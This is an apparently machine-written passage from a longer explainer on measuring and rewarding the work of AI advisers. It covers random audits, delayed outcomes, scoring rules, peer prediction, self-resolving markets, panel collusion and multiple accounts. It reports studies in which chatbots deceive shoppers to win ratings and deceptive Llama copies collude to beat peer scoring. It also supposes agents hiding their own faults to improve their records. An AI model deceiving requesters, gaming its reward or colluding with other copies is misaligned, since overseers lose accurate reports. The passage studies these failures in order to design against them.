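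People often merge their own agents' work quickly. Qi and colleagues found 306 performance fixes that operators had merged from their own agents. The operators merged 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of these fast merges had no written comment. One project owner merged a 19-line fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to save some audio data so that the program wouldn't have to recalculate it. But the new code checked the saved data against decoded audio that it never stored, so the program kept recalculating. The owner may have tested the change privately, but a designer would see only a merge in the record.

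Complaints can be biased in the same way as approvals. Suppose that two advisers each deliver faulty work on 10% of jobs, and that requesters know the first is an AI but believe the second is a person. If they report 60% of the first adviser's faults and only 30% of the second's, the first receives six complaints per hundred jobs and the second receives three. A reputation system that deducts a fixed amount per complaint would penalise the first adviser twice as heavily for work of the same quality. To correct this, the operator needs to check some jobs that drew no complaint and estimate how often each adviser's faults go unreported. Without that correction, an adviser may find it easier to reduce complaints by turning down demanding requesters than by improving its work.

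## When can later audits repair a weak label?

An operator can audit finished jobs that drew no complaint by choosing a sample and paying someone to examine it more closely than the tests did. Other evidence appears as people use the work, such as when a maintainer reverts a change, the nightly billing run fails, or one file needs repeated repairs. These outcomes cost little to collect, but they reveal faults only in the parts of the work that somebody used, and they depend on what other people did afterwards. An auditor can also test unused parts, such as a rollback procedure that nobody has needed yet.

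### What happens to AI-written code after a merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by AI agents for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, the project later merged a fix that edited at least one of the same files. That figure is easy to compute automatically, but it greatly overstates the number of faults. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each later change repaired something the original pull request had introduced, and they checked a sample of its judgments by hand. By this stricter test, only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fault that was later fixed.

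Within the same projects and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Only 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of human ones had a verified fix. Strengthened tests found faults in a much larger share of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, partly because maintainers had already screened the merged pull requests, and probably also because many faults go unnoticed for a month or longer.

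The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. This saves the requester work, but if the label counts fixes against the agent, the agent could improve its record by leaving its mistakes alone or by repairing them in a pull request described as a new feature.

Counting reverts instead of fixes ranks the agents differently. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts reverts in a sample of 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days. Projects reverted the work of OpenAI's agent Codex at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The revert rates of three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Yet in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 5.5% of Codex's pull requests received a verified fix, compared with 3.7% of Devin's. Both results may be right, since a project can patch a small fault and revert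 a large one. The samples also differ, and the fix rates for individual agents don't adjust for the projects they worked on.

A third measure is how long merged code stays unmodified. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much comparisons of agent and human code on this measure depend on the method used. They followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and ran 88 analyses. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin works on its own, and its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses when each line counted as independent evidence. That fell to 3 of 22 when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. When they compared Devin's code only with human code in the same project, they found no difference in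 any analysis.

The reason for a change is also hard to establish. A maintainer may rewrite a line because it was wrong or because the project now needs something else. Rahman and colleagues found that rules based on keywords in the change description agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models reached 0.69 to 0.72. People seemed to modify Devin's code and human-written code for different reasons only when the keyword rules were used to classify the changes.

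These studies compare large groups, but a label has to apply to a single job. A designer who rewards an adviser by how long its code survives must decide in advance what counts as a change, how long to wait and how to treat a change in requirements. The comparison with human code also goes out of date quickly. The pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied come from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since then.

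### Asking again once the outcome is known

A requester who has used the result can judge it better than one who has only read the report. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how using these later judgments affects a model's training. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them.

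The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the rater knew whether the purchase had met the shopper's needs. A larger language model simulated the shoppers, the raters and the outcomes. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available televisions had it. The version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other version answered truthfully.

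The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, who used chatbots trained in each way.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that does not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings are almost equal, so a requester relying on them could not have told the good chatbot from the bad one. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and pre-generated chatbot answers, but the difference in benefit is large.

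Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes do not need to be accurate. The simulator can work without seeing the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot cannot distort the outcomes. However, any fixed bias in the simulator remains. For example, if the simulator always overrated cheap televisions, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

What people learn in hindsight also depends on what they decided. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have received a lower rating for it.

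### How many jobs to audit

Audits can repair a weak label even if the requester can afford to audit only a sample of jobs. Della Penna analyses a scheme in which a lottery selects a share *p* of jobs for audit. The audit verdict is the reference label and settles those jobs, while the ordinary label settles the rest. He places the scheme in a tradition that goes back to Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification, which studies contracts where one party must pay to check what the other privately knows.

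Audited jobs have no leakage, and the others have leakage of at most ε, so the leakage of the whole scheme is (1 − *p*)ε. The earlier condition for guaranteeing a faithful report, *m* > D + 2Lε, then becomes

*m* > D + 2L(1 − *p*)ε

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > 1 − (*m* − D) / (2Lε)

In the running example, the honest report's lead on the reference label is *m* = 0.25, the adviser's outside interest is D = 0.1 and the payment range is L = 1. With ε = 0.1, the requester must audit more than 1 − 0.15/0.2 = 25% of jobs. If a job costs 1 to settle normally and 20 to settle by audit, the expected cost at that threshold is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75 per job.

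| Leakage ε | Audit share needed | Expected cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No audits needed | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | More than 25% | 5.75 |
| 0.15 | More than 50% | 10.50 |
| 0.30 | More than 75% | 15.25 |

The last row applies to the adviser whose migration cannot be rolled back but still has a 30% chance of passing the tests. Random audits are an expensive remedy for tests that weak. Better tests that cut the leakage from 0.30 to 0.15 would save the requester 4.75 per job, so the requester should usually fix the known gaps in the tests first and use audits for what remains.

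An audit rate below the threshold provides no guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and a 15% audit rate, the leakage is 0.085, and the honest report's lead of 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08 is smaller than the outside interest of 0.1. In this example, the guarantee requires leakage below 0.075, however the requester achieves it. An evaluator that reliably stayed below that level without audits would be the better purchase at any price under 5.75.

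Larger payments reduce the amount of auditing needed, but only up to a point. With ε = 0.15, doubling the payments lowers the required audit share from 50% to about 33%, but no payment can lower it below about 17%.

The formula assumes that the audit's verdict is correct. An auditor who never tries a rollback will miss the same fault that the tests missed, and one who relies on the adviser's account of the job can reintroduce the leakage.

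### Who gets audited

The adviser must not be able to predict or change its chance of an audit. Suppose a requester has equal numbers of large and small migrations, and audits half of the large ones and none of the small ones. The average audit rate is 25%, but the adviser knows the size of each job, so it knows that a small one won't be audited. The full leakage remains on small migrations and the guarantee fails, even if the requester audits more of the large ones.

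Selecting jobs by the content of the report is worse still, because if the requester audits the reports that sound doubtful, the adviser will write confident ones. Della Penna proposes that the requester commit to the lottery beforehand, for example by using a public source of random numbers. The requester can still audit risky jobs more often, as long as the chance of an audit stays at or above the threshold for every kind of job the adviser can recognise. The requester should also copy the finished work before the draw, so that an adviser who learns of an audit can't quietly repair the fault.

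In this scheme, the audit verdict replaces the ordinary label. Della Penna warns that if a requester instead uses both and fines the adviser when they disagree, honest advisers will sometimes pay the fine. For example, if two evaluators each independently pass a borderline migration half the time, they will disagree on half of such migrations even when nobody has manipulated anything.

Fines have another limit when a forecast changes the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who may fail an audit, with a higher chance of failing the further its forecast is from its true belief. Suppose an adviser believes that a migration has a 0.7 chance of success. A more optimistic forecast makes the staff work harder, which moves the true chance halfway towards the forecast. If the adviser earns a Brier score and the chance of failing the audit is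 the square of its exaggeration, its best forecast is

0.7 + 0.1/*c*

where *c* is the fine. A fine of 1 produces a forecast of 0.8, and a fine of 10 produces 0.71. No finite fine produces exactly 0.7, because a tiny exaggeration brings a small gain and an even smaller risk. Chan proves that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule in the model, except when the true chance is exactly 0.5 or the event is certain either way.

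Chan's alternative combines a flat fee with the audit penalty, so the adviser gains nothing by changing the outcome. It requires an auditor who can detect any difference, however small, between what the adviser reports and what the adviser believes, and few auditors could. Chan also asks how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A model has no money to lose, so the penalty must affect it through training or through the decisions of its provider, who can lose money.

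### Random private tests

A requester can also make an evaluation's content unpredictable. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that trains a system to score well and an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws a test at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might be tested.

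Hidden tests can lead to good work on requirements that the evaluator has never thought of. Suppose the requester has no rollback test, but the adviser thinks one is likely and so prepares a rollback. The benefit depends on that mistaken belief. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss from incomplete tests stays small if the developer's beliefs about the tests are close to what society needs. A developer that correctly guesses which requirements are untested will neglect them, just as it would if the tests were published.

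Repeated testing reveals the hidden tasks to the developer. In the model, the upper bound on the loss reaches half its maximum once the developer has seen as many random draws as there are tasks. With 400 tasks, that takes 100 rounds if the evaluator reveals 4 tasks per round and 25 rounds if it reveals 16. Using fewer tasks per round slows the disclosure but makes each score noisier.

The remedy is to keep adding tasks from areas that the current set neglects. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator that could test only four of eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing without updates, but with them it rose at first and then fell. The developers were also simulated, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how real companies respond.

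Incident reports are one way to find the neglected areas. If a rollback fails in one project, evaluators can test for that failure in the next, even if it comes too late to change the first adviser's payment.

### Evidence that arrives late

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but it also weakens the incentive. In the 30-day data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes arrived within the first week. So waiting another three weeks would roughly double the number of faults the label catches, but the adviser would wait four times as long for its money.

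The delay matters most when the adviser's outside interest pays off sooner than its score. Suppose the requester holds back all payments for a year, and the adviser values money a year from now at 80% of money today. The maintenance contract still arrives at once. Compared with today's contract, the delayed score is worth only 0.8 times as much, so the condition becomes

0.8 × [*m* − 2L(1 − *p*)ε] > D

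With the same numbers and ε = 0.1, the required audit share rises from 25% to 37.5%. If the adviser valued the delayed money at 40% or less, even auditing every job would not restore the guarantee. The requester could offset the delay with larger payments or delay the decision on the maintenance contract as well.

If a requester pays at once and tries to reclaim the money after a bad audit, the adviser may already be gone. If half of all advisers disappear before the audit for unrelated reasons, a 50% audit rate deters no more than a 25% rate would if everyone stayed. An adviser that plans to leave is not deterred. A software provider can easily change names by opening a new account or replacing one model with another, which leaves any damaged reputation with the old name.

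The requester can tie the penalty to the job by holding the payment in escrow or requiring a deposit, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on finding the adviser later. Both methods cost honest advisers money while they wait, and a small provider may be unable to afford a large deposit.

In training, the audit has to finish before the developer uses the label. Cursor's cycle for updating Composer took about five hours, far too short for most reverts or failures to appear. A developer could save those cases and train on them months later, but by then the model will have changed.

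### Plans that nobody carried out

The requester can audit and observe outcomes for only the migration that took place, which the adviser helped to choose. Raising the audit rate cannot remove this limitation.

Suppose an adviser believes that plan A has a 0.6 chance of success and plan B only 0.1. The requester always runs the plan with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with a negative Brier score, where higher is better. If the adviser is honest, the requester runs plan A, and the adviser expects a score of −0.24. If the adviser instead claims that plan A has only a 0.05 chance, the requester runs plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the adviser expects −0.09. Plan B will probably fail, as the adviser forecast. Even a perfect audit would then confirm that forecast without exposing the lie about plan A, because plan A was never run.

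Della Penna cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the requester always picks the plan with the highest forecast. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. Under such a rule, an honest forecast of 0.1 has the same expected score as an honest forecast of 0.9, so the adviser has no reason to prefer the better plan.

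Paying a bonus of 1 whenever the chosen plan succeeds breaks the symmetry. The adviser's expected payment for an honest forecast of *p* becomes *p*², which is 0.36 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B. An adviser with no other stake will now recommend plan A and forecast it honestly. But it can still state any number below 0.6 for plan B, because nobody will test that forecast. This matters if the requester wants a fallback or needs to know how close the choice was.

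Honest forecasts for every plan require every plan to have some chance of being run. Della Penna credits this result to Chen, Kash and colleagues. Suppose the requester runs the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and divides each score by the chance that it would run that plan. A plan with a 10% chance is thus scored at ten times its weight. Whichever plan is the favourite, the adviser's expected payment is

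0.9 × (favourite's score / 0.9) + 0.1 × (other plan's score / 0.1)

which is simply the sum of the two scores. Steering the decision no longer changes the total. An honest adviser expects −0.24 − 0.09 = −0.33. Claiming 0.05 for plan A lowers this by 0.55², or about 0.30.

To maintain these incentives, the requester must sometimes run a plan that it expects to fail. If a successful migration is worth $100,000, choosing plan B 10% of the time costs an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $5,000 per job. Reducing plan B's chance to 1% cuts the cost to $500, but its score is then multiplied by 100, and one unlucky result could bankrupt the adviser. The requester also has to accept the first draw, because if it keeps drawing until the better plan comes up, the advisers will learn that the other plan never runs.

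Few organisations would knowingly run a bad migration on live customer data. Rehearsing every plan on a small copy of the system would give each forecast an outcome at much lower risk. But the score would then reward predicting the rehearsal's outcome, and the rehearsal may miss problems that appear only at full scale.

### Recommendations that nobody followed

Suppose a requester always carries out one provider's plans and records a challenger's alternatives without ever running them. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies whether an observer can eventually tell which provider is better informed. In the model, one provider knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about winning the comparison.

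If the incumbent and the challenger choose at the same time, a simple score can identify which is better informed. With two possible plans, the score rises by the value of the plan carried out when their choices match and falls by that value when they differ. The incumbent wins if the average score is positive, so it tries to match the challenger, while the challenger tries to differ. Because the stakes depend on the value of the plan carried out, the one who knows more about the plans' values can outplay the other over many rounds.

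However, this contest leads to bad decisions. If everyone knows that one plan is worth 9 and the other is worth 1, the incumbent's best strategy is to choose the better plan only 10% of the time, which yields an average of 1.8 when 9 was available every time. Babichenko proves that with two plans, no score of this general kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the achievable value, and a requester could get half by tossing a coin.

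If one side sees the other's choice first, no such score works in general. But the order can matter when one option is safe and has a known value. Suppose the safe option is to stay on the old platform and the alternative is to migrate. If the challenger speaks first and recommends staying, an incumbent who knows better can still migrate, and the result will show who was right. But if the incumbent speaks first and decides to stay, a challenger who knows that migrating would have gone well has no way to prove it. A requester comparing advisers on such decisions should therefore record the challenger's recommendation before the incumbent decides.

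Babichenko also describes ways to avoid the conflict between identifying the better adviser and making good decisions. The requester can hold the contest only in increasingly rare rounds and reward good results in the rest. Or it can alternate between carrying out each adviser's plans and compare the results.

The requester can also ask both the incumbent and the challenger to forecast how the chosen plan will turn out, and favour the one with the smaller squared error. This lets a challenger build a track record even if the requester never runs one of its plans. In the model, the better-informed side forecasts better because it knows more about every plan. Real advisers often know most about their own plans, so a challenger might forecast the incumbent's plan poorly and still be right that its own would have gone better.

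## Can the judgments of other advisers replace a missing test?

An adviser can build a track record from forecasts only if later events show whether they were right. That may never happen for a forecast about the migration's rollback procedure, because the requester has no automated check for the procedure and might not need it for years. Other advisers could still read the procedure, try parts of it and judge whether it would work, and the requester could use their combined verdict as the label. The requester would have to know enough to ask about rollback, and would have to give the advisers a reason to look carefully and report what they found.

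### Paying for agreement

Suppose that half of all rollback procedures are sound, and that a reviewer approves 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the faulty ones. These numbers come from a product-review example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). The simplest payment rule pays a reviewer 1 if its verdict matches another reviewer's and 0 otherwise.

Under that payment, a reviewer that finds a fault does better to hide it. Reviewers find faults in 35% of procedures, and after one of them has found a fault, the chance that another will approve the same procedure is

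(0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 ≈ 0.54

The reviewer therefore expects to earn 0.54 for approving and 0.46 for reporting the fault. If all reviewers approve everything without reading it, their verdicts always match and each earns 1, compared with an average of 0.625 when everyone is honest.

Miller and colleagues propose peer prediction, which rewards a reviewer according to how well its verdict predicts another reviewer's. The reviewer reports only whether it found a fault. From that report, the requester works out the probability that the other reviewer will approve and applies a proper scoring rule to it. The probability is 0.54 after a reported fault and 0.71 after an approval. Under the Brier score, a reviewer that found a fault has an expected score of −0.249 if it reports the fault and −0.280 if it approves. A reviewer that found no fault has an expected score of −0.205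 if it approves and −0.236 if it invents a fault. In both cases, the honest report has the higher expected score, provided the other reviewer is honest.

Blanket approval remains a problem because, in this example, reviewers score higher when they all approve everything than when they all report honestly. Each approval implies a 0.71 chance that another reviewer will approve. If everyone approves everything, the other reviewer always does, so every reviewer scores −0.083, while honest reviewers average −0.220. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by abandoning it alone, but blanket approval is also an equilibrium here.

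The requester also needs to know how common sound procedures are and how often reviewers approve sound and unsound ones, much as surrogate scoring rules require known error rates. The requester might estimate these figures from past jobs or a few audited cases.

The payments must also cover the work of reviewing. Miller and colleagues show that the requester can scale up all the scores until an honest examination is worth its cost, but this can take very large payments. A reviewer that approves without reading has an expected score of −0.231, only 0.011 less than one that examines the procedure honestly. If an examination costs $50, the requester has to pay about $4,600 per point of Brier score to make it worthwhile. The payment for an approval then differs by almost $2,000 depending on what one other reviewer decides.

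### Scoring each adviser against the rest

A larger panel gives a steadier label than a single reviewer. With a leave-one-out label, the requester scores each adviser against the majority judgment of the others. The label excludes the adviser's own report, so leakage is zero as long as the others haven't seen it.

Della Penna compares this label with paying everyone according to the shared decision. In his model, the right decision depends on two yes-or-no facts. For the migration, the facts could be which of two file formats the old billing system writes and which the new platform reads. The billing run works if the formats match. For each fact, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a separate panel checks each fact. The requester takes the majority answer from each panel and compares the two answers.

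Let every adviser be right 80% of the time, and let each earn 1 for matching the majority of the rest of its panel, with a coin toss to settle ties. If that majority is right with probability μ, an honest answer earns more than the opposite answer by

*m* = (2 × 0.8 − 1) × (2μ − 1)

In a panel of 3, the other two produce a correct label 80% of the time, so *m* is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a panel of 11, the other ten produce a correct label 98% of the time, so *m* rises to about 0.58.

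If payment instead depends only on the shared decision and the outcome, an adviser's answer affects its payment only when it changes the panel's majority. In a panel of 3, the other two must disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In a panel of 11, the other ten must split five to five, which happens with probability 0.026. With a payment range of 1, *m* can't exceed these probabilities.

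| Advisers checking each fact | *m* with a leave-one-out label | Highest possible *m* on the shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| 21 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

A small margin may not cover the cost of honest work. Suppose checking a file format costs an adviser 0.05 and guessing costs nothing. In a panel of 11, checking raises the adviser's expected payment by 0.29 under the leave-one-out label but by at most 0.013 under the shared decision. A requester who used the shared decision would have to raise payments to almost four times their current level to make checking worthwhile.

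Della Penna also concludes that the payments needed to overcome a fixed outside interest grow exponentially with the size of the panel. That holds for a bribe tied to the adviser's own answer. It seems too pessimistic for an adviser that only wants a particular decision, because an adviser that rarely changes the decision also rarely gains from changing it.

All these figures assume that the advisers err independently given the true file format, so one adviser's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it. Rewarding agreement is also safe here only because both answers are equally likely beforehand. If 95% of rollback procedures were sound, a procedure would still have an 83% chance of being sound after an adviser with 80% accuracy found a fault in it. That adviser would expect the majority to approve, and would have a higher expected reward if it approved too.

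### Letting a later forecast stand in for the outcome

A panel can also report in sequence, so that each adviser builds on what the earlier ones found. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which the final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Each adviser sees all earlier forecasts and states its own probability that the rollback would work. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the adviser's forecast is *q*₁ and the final one is *r*, the adviser receives

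*r* × ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))

An adviser that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it is 0.3. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so advisers can't profit by all agreeing on the opening forecast.

The final adviser can plausibly stand in for the missing test because it has everyone else's information as well as its own. But unlike the reviewers behind a leave-one-out label, it has read the report it helps to score, so an earlier adviser could try to mislead it. The market therefore scores each adviser against a forecast made at least *k* steps later, by which time other advisers' evidence has diluted any false claim. The last *k* advisers receive a flat fee instead.

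When each adviser receives a yes-or-no signal that is 80% accurate, the paper's formula gives *k* = 6, so the last six advisers receive the flat fee instead of being scored. To score 14 advisers on average, a requester would set the closing probability at 1/(14 + 6), or 5%. Each adviser would then have a 26% chance of receiving the flat fee.

Few requesters could find twenty independent opinions on one rollback procedure. The proof also assumes that the advisers reason perfectly, start with the same beliefs and hold evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. It ignores the resources needed to gather that evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues say that empirical tests are the most important next step.

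*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, classes the design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market. It is sceptical about settling ordinary prediction markets at their own final prices, because those prices would then have no tie to anything outside the market. In one case, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of the replications. However, the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in a market that settles itself.

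### Experiments with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to long written answers. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. If reading answer A raises the expert's probability for answer B from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the participant that wrote A scores ln 10, or about 2.3. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and never uses an answer key.

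In theory, this removes the reward for blanket approval. If the expert knows everyone will approve, the first approval doesn't help it predict the next, so nobody earns a reward. But a real expert might not know about such an arrangement, in which case the first approval could still help.

Qiu and colleagues credit Schoenebeck and Yu with the basic theorem. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues' new theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that the beliefs are drawn independently from the same population, the differences are bounded, and there are many participants and experts. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies gains very little.

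The formula can require very large numbers of participants and experts. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and neither reading another answer nor switching to another model's beliefs changes an answer's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. Keeping the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The theorem doesn't show that smaller groups would work, though they may in practice.

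In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, which answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters. To repair the damaged Llama model, the researchers trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer score.

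This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge, whether the judge had 135 million parameters or 7 billion. But three of the four participants were honest, which probably made truthful answers easier to identify.

Peer prediction was also better than small judges at detecting deception by larger models. The judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participant was more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it reads because it cannot solve the problem alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

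These results are better suited to ranking models than to labelling one migration. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model question by question, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the participant.

A score that detects deception may still be poor at detecting mistakes. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

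| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the figures are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. But with the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive lower peer scores. A requester with a capable judge would have done better to ask that judge directly. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so even this method needs some verified cases.

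### Peers that make the same mistakes

Panels of language models may badly violate the independence assumption, especially if several advisers use the same underlying model. Suppose 11 copies of one model all make the same mistake on 15% of facts, and make enough independent errors on the rest to bring each copy's accuracy to 80%. Each copy then matches the majority of the others 95% of the time, up from 79% when all errors are independent. The majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 85%, and adding more copies can't raise it. An adviser that uses a different model and gets those facts right will earn nothing on them.

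The payments and the rate of agreement would both make this panel look unusually good. Honest reporting doesn't correct the error, because the advisers believe the wrong answer.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may depend heavily on the subject. In mathematics, average peer scores rose with average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. In the humanities the correlation was close to zero, and in general knowledge it was −0.56. Shared misconceptions could produce this pattern, since a false fact can spread through every model's training data. The method was also worse at detecting deception outside science and mathematics. Qiu and colleagues offer a different explanation for that result, that models' beliefs differ more in those other subjects. They did not measure how often the models made the same mistake.

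A requester can reduce shared errors by choosing reviewers built on different models and counting those built on the same model as one vote. Reviewers from different companies can still make the same errors, so the requester should compare their mistakes on past jobs whose results are known. It can also ask reviewers to run the rollback on a test copy and submit the output. Eleven copies of a model may all be wrong about what a command does, but running the command can correct the error. Without outside evidence of this kind, none of the peer-scoring designs can detect a mistake that every reviewer shares.

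Models prefer their own text, which creates a related bias when the panel judges another adviser's work. A leave-one-out label excludes the author's verdict but keeps the verdicts of reviewers built on the same model. Hiding the author's name may not help if those reviewers recognise the writing. Della Penna recommends using a different model for the evaluation. Narrow questions should help too, because "Did the rollback restore every record?" leaves less room for taste than "Is the plan good?"

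In the method used by Qiu and colleagues, two participants with a similar style might predict each other's answers well for reasons unrelated to truth. To check for this, the researchers used honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, in equal numbers. Peer prediction again detected deception better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Similarity among honest answers therefore can't explain the whole result, although the test did not measure self-preference directly.

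### Collusion and multiple accounts

Zero leakage stops an adviser's report from affecting its own label, but it doesn't stop a group from coordinating. If 11 advisers agree to always give the same answer, each matches its leave-one-out label every time, compared with 79% of the time if they work honestly. Copies of one model might settle on this strategy without communicating, because they reason alike.

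Qiu and colleagues tested panels of four Llama copies in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The paper's theorems cover only a model that deceives alone.

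When advisers review many similar jobs, the requester can discount agreement unrelated to the particular job by paying them for how much more often they agree on the same job than on two different jobs. In the rollback example, two honest reviewers agree 62.5% of the time on the same procedure and 54.5% of the time on different procedures, so they earn 0.08. Reviewers who approve everything earn 0 because they always agree in both cases. But reviewers can collude by reporting a fault whenever the procedure's file name has an even number of letters. If half of the names do, they agree on every procedure and on half of the mismatched pairs, and earn 0.5.

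Colluders can also exploit a self-resolving market. By taking turns, they can raise the forecast from 0.5 to 0.99 and share a total payment of about 0.64, whether or not the rollback works. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a design that would prevent this, in which the requester trusts the last *k* advisers. The colluders then lose money if those advisers conclude that the forecast was wrong. The requester has to find trusted advisers and keep the colluders from reaching them, but needs only enough of them to close the market.

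One owner can collude alone by entering several accounts. Della Penna notes that leave-one-out labels don't work here if they exclude only the named account. The table shows what happens in a panel of 11 when one owner submits the same answer from several accounts and the other advisers are independent, honest and 80% accurate.

| Owner's accounts | How the owner chooses its answer | Owner's accounts match their labels | Other advisers match theirs |
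|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks honestly | 79% | 79% |
| 3 | Checks once and copies the answer | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | Guesses once and copies the answer | 56% | 71% |
| 6 | Checks once and copies the answer | 97% | 68% |
| 6 | Guesses once and copies the answer | 92% | 50% |

With three accounts, the owner earns slightly more per account than an honest adviser and does a third of the work. With six accounts, the owner doesn't need to check anything. Its answer becomes the label for everyone else, so honest advisers do no better than chance whenever the owner guesses.

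The requester can repair the label by excluding all of an owner's accounts when it scores any one of them. If it scores the six accounts against only the five outside advisers, guessing matches the label 50% of the time and honest checking matches it 77% of the time. The requester should also count each owner as one vote when it computes the other advisers' labels, and pay each owner for only one answer, since copies add no evidence.

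These remedies require the requester to know who owns each account. Demanding proof of identity or a deposit for every account makes it harder for a provider to operate under several names. A requester that can't verify ownership would do better to pick reviewers from organisations it already knows than to open the panel to anyone who applies.

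## What changes when several signals are combined?

Tests, requesters and reviewers are wrong in different ways, so a label based on several of them might catch faults that any one would miss. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no single kind of check is easy to run, faithful to what people want and hard to game all at once. How well a combination makes up for these weaknesses depends on the rule for turning several verdicts into one label.

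Suppose again that 60% of migrations are sound, and that the tests pass 95% of sound migrations and 30% of faulty ones. Suppose also that the requester accepts 80% of sound migrations and 40% of faulty ones, and that a panel of peers approves 85% of sound migrations and 25% of faulty ones. The errors of these three signals are independent within each group.

If the tests and the requester must both approve, 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of sound work passes, and so does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of faulty work. The chance that passing work is sound is therefore

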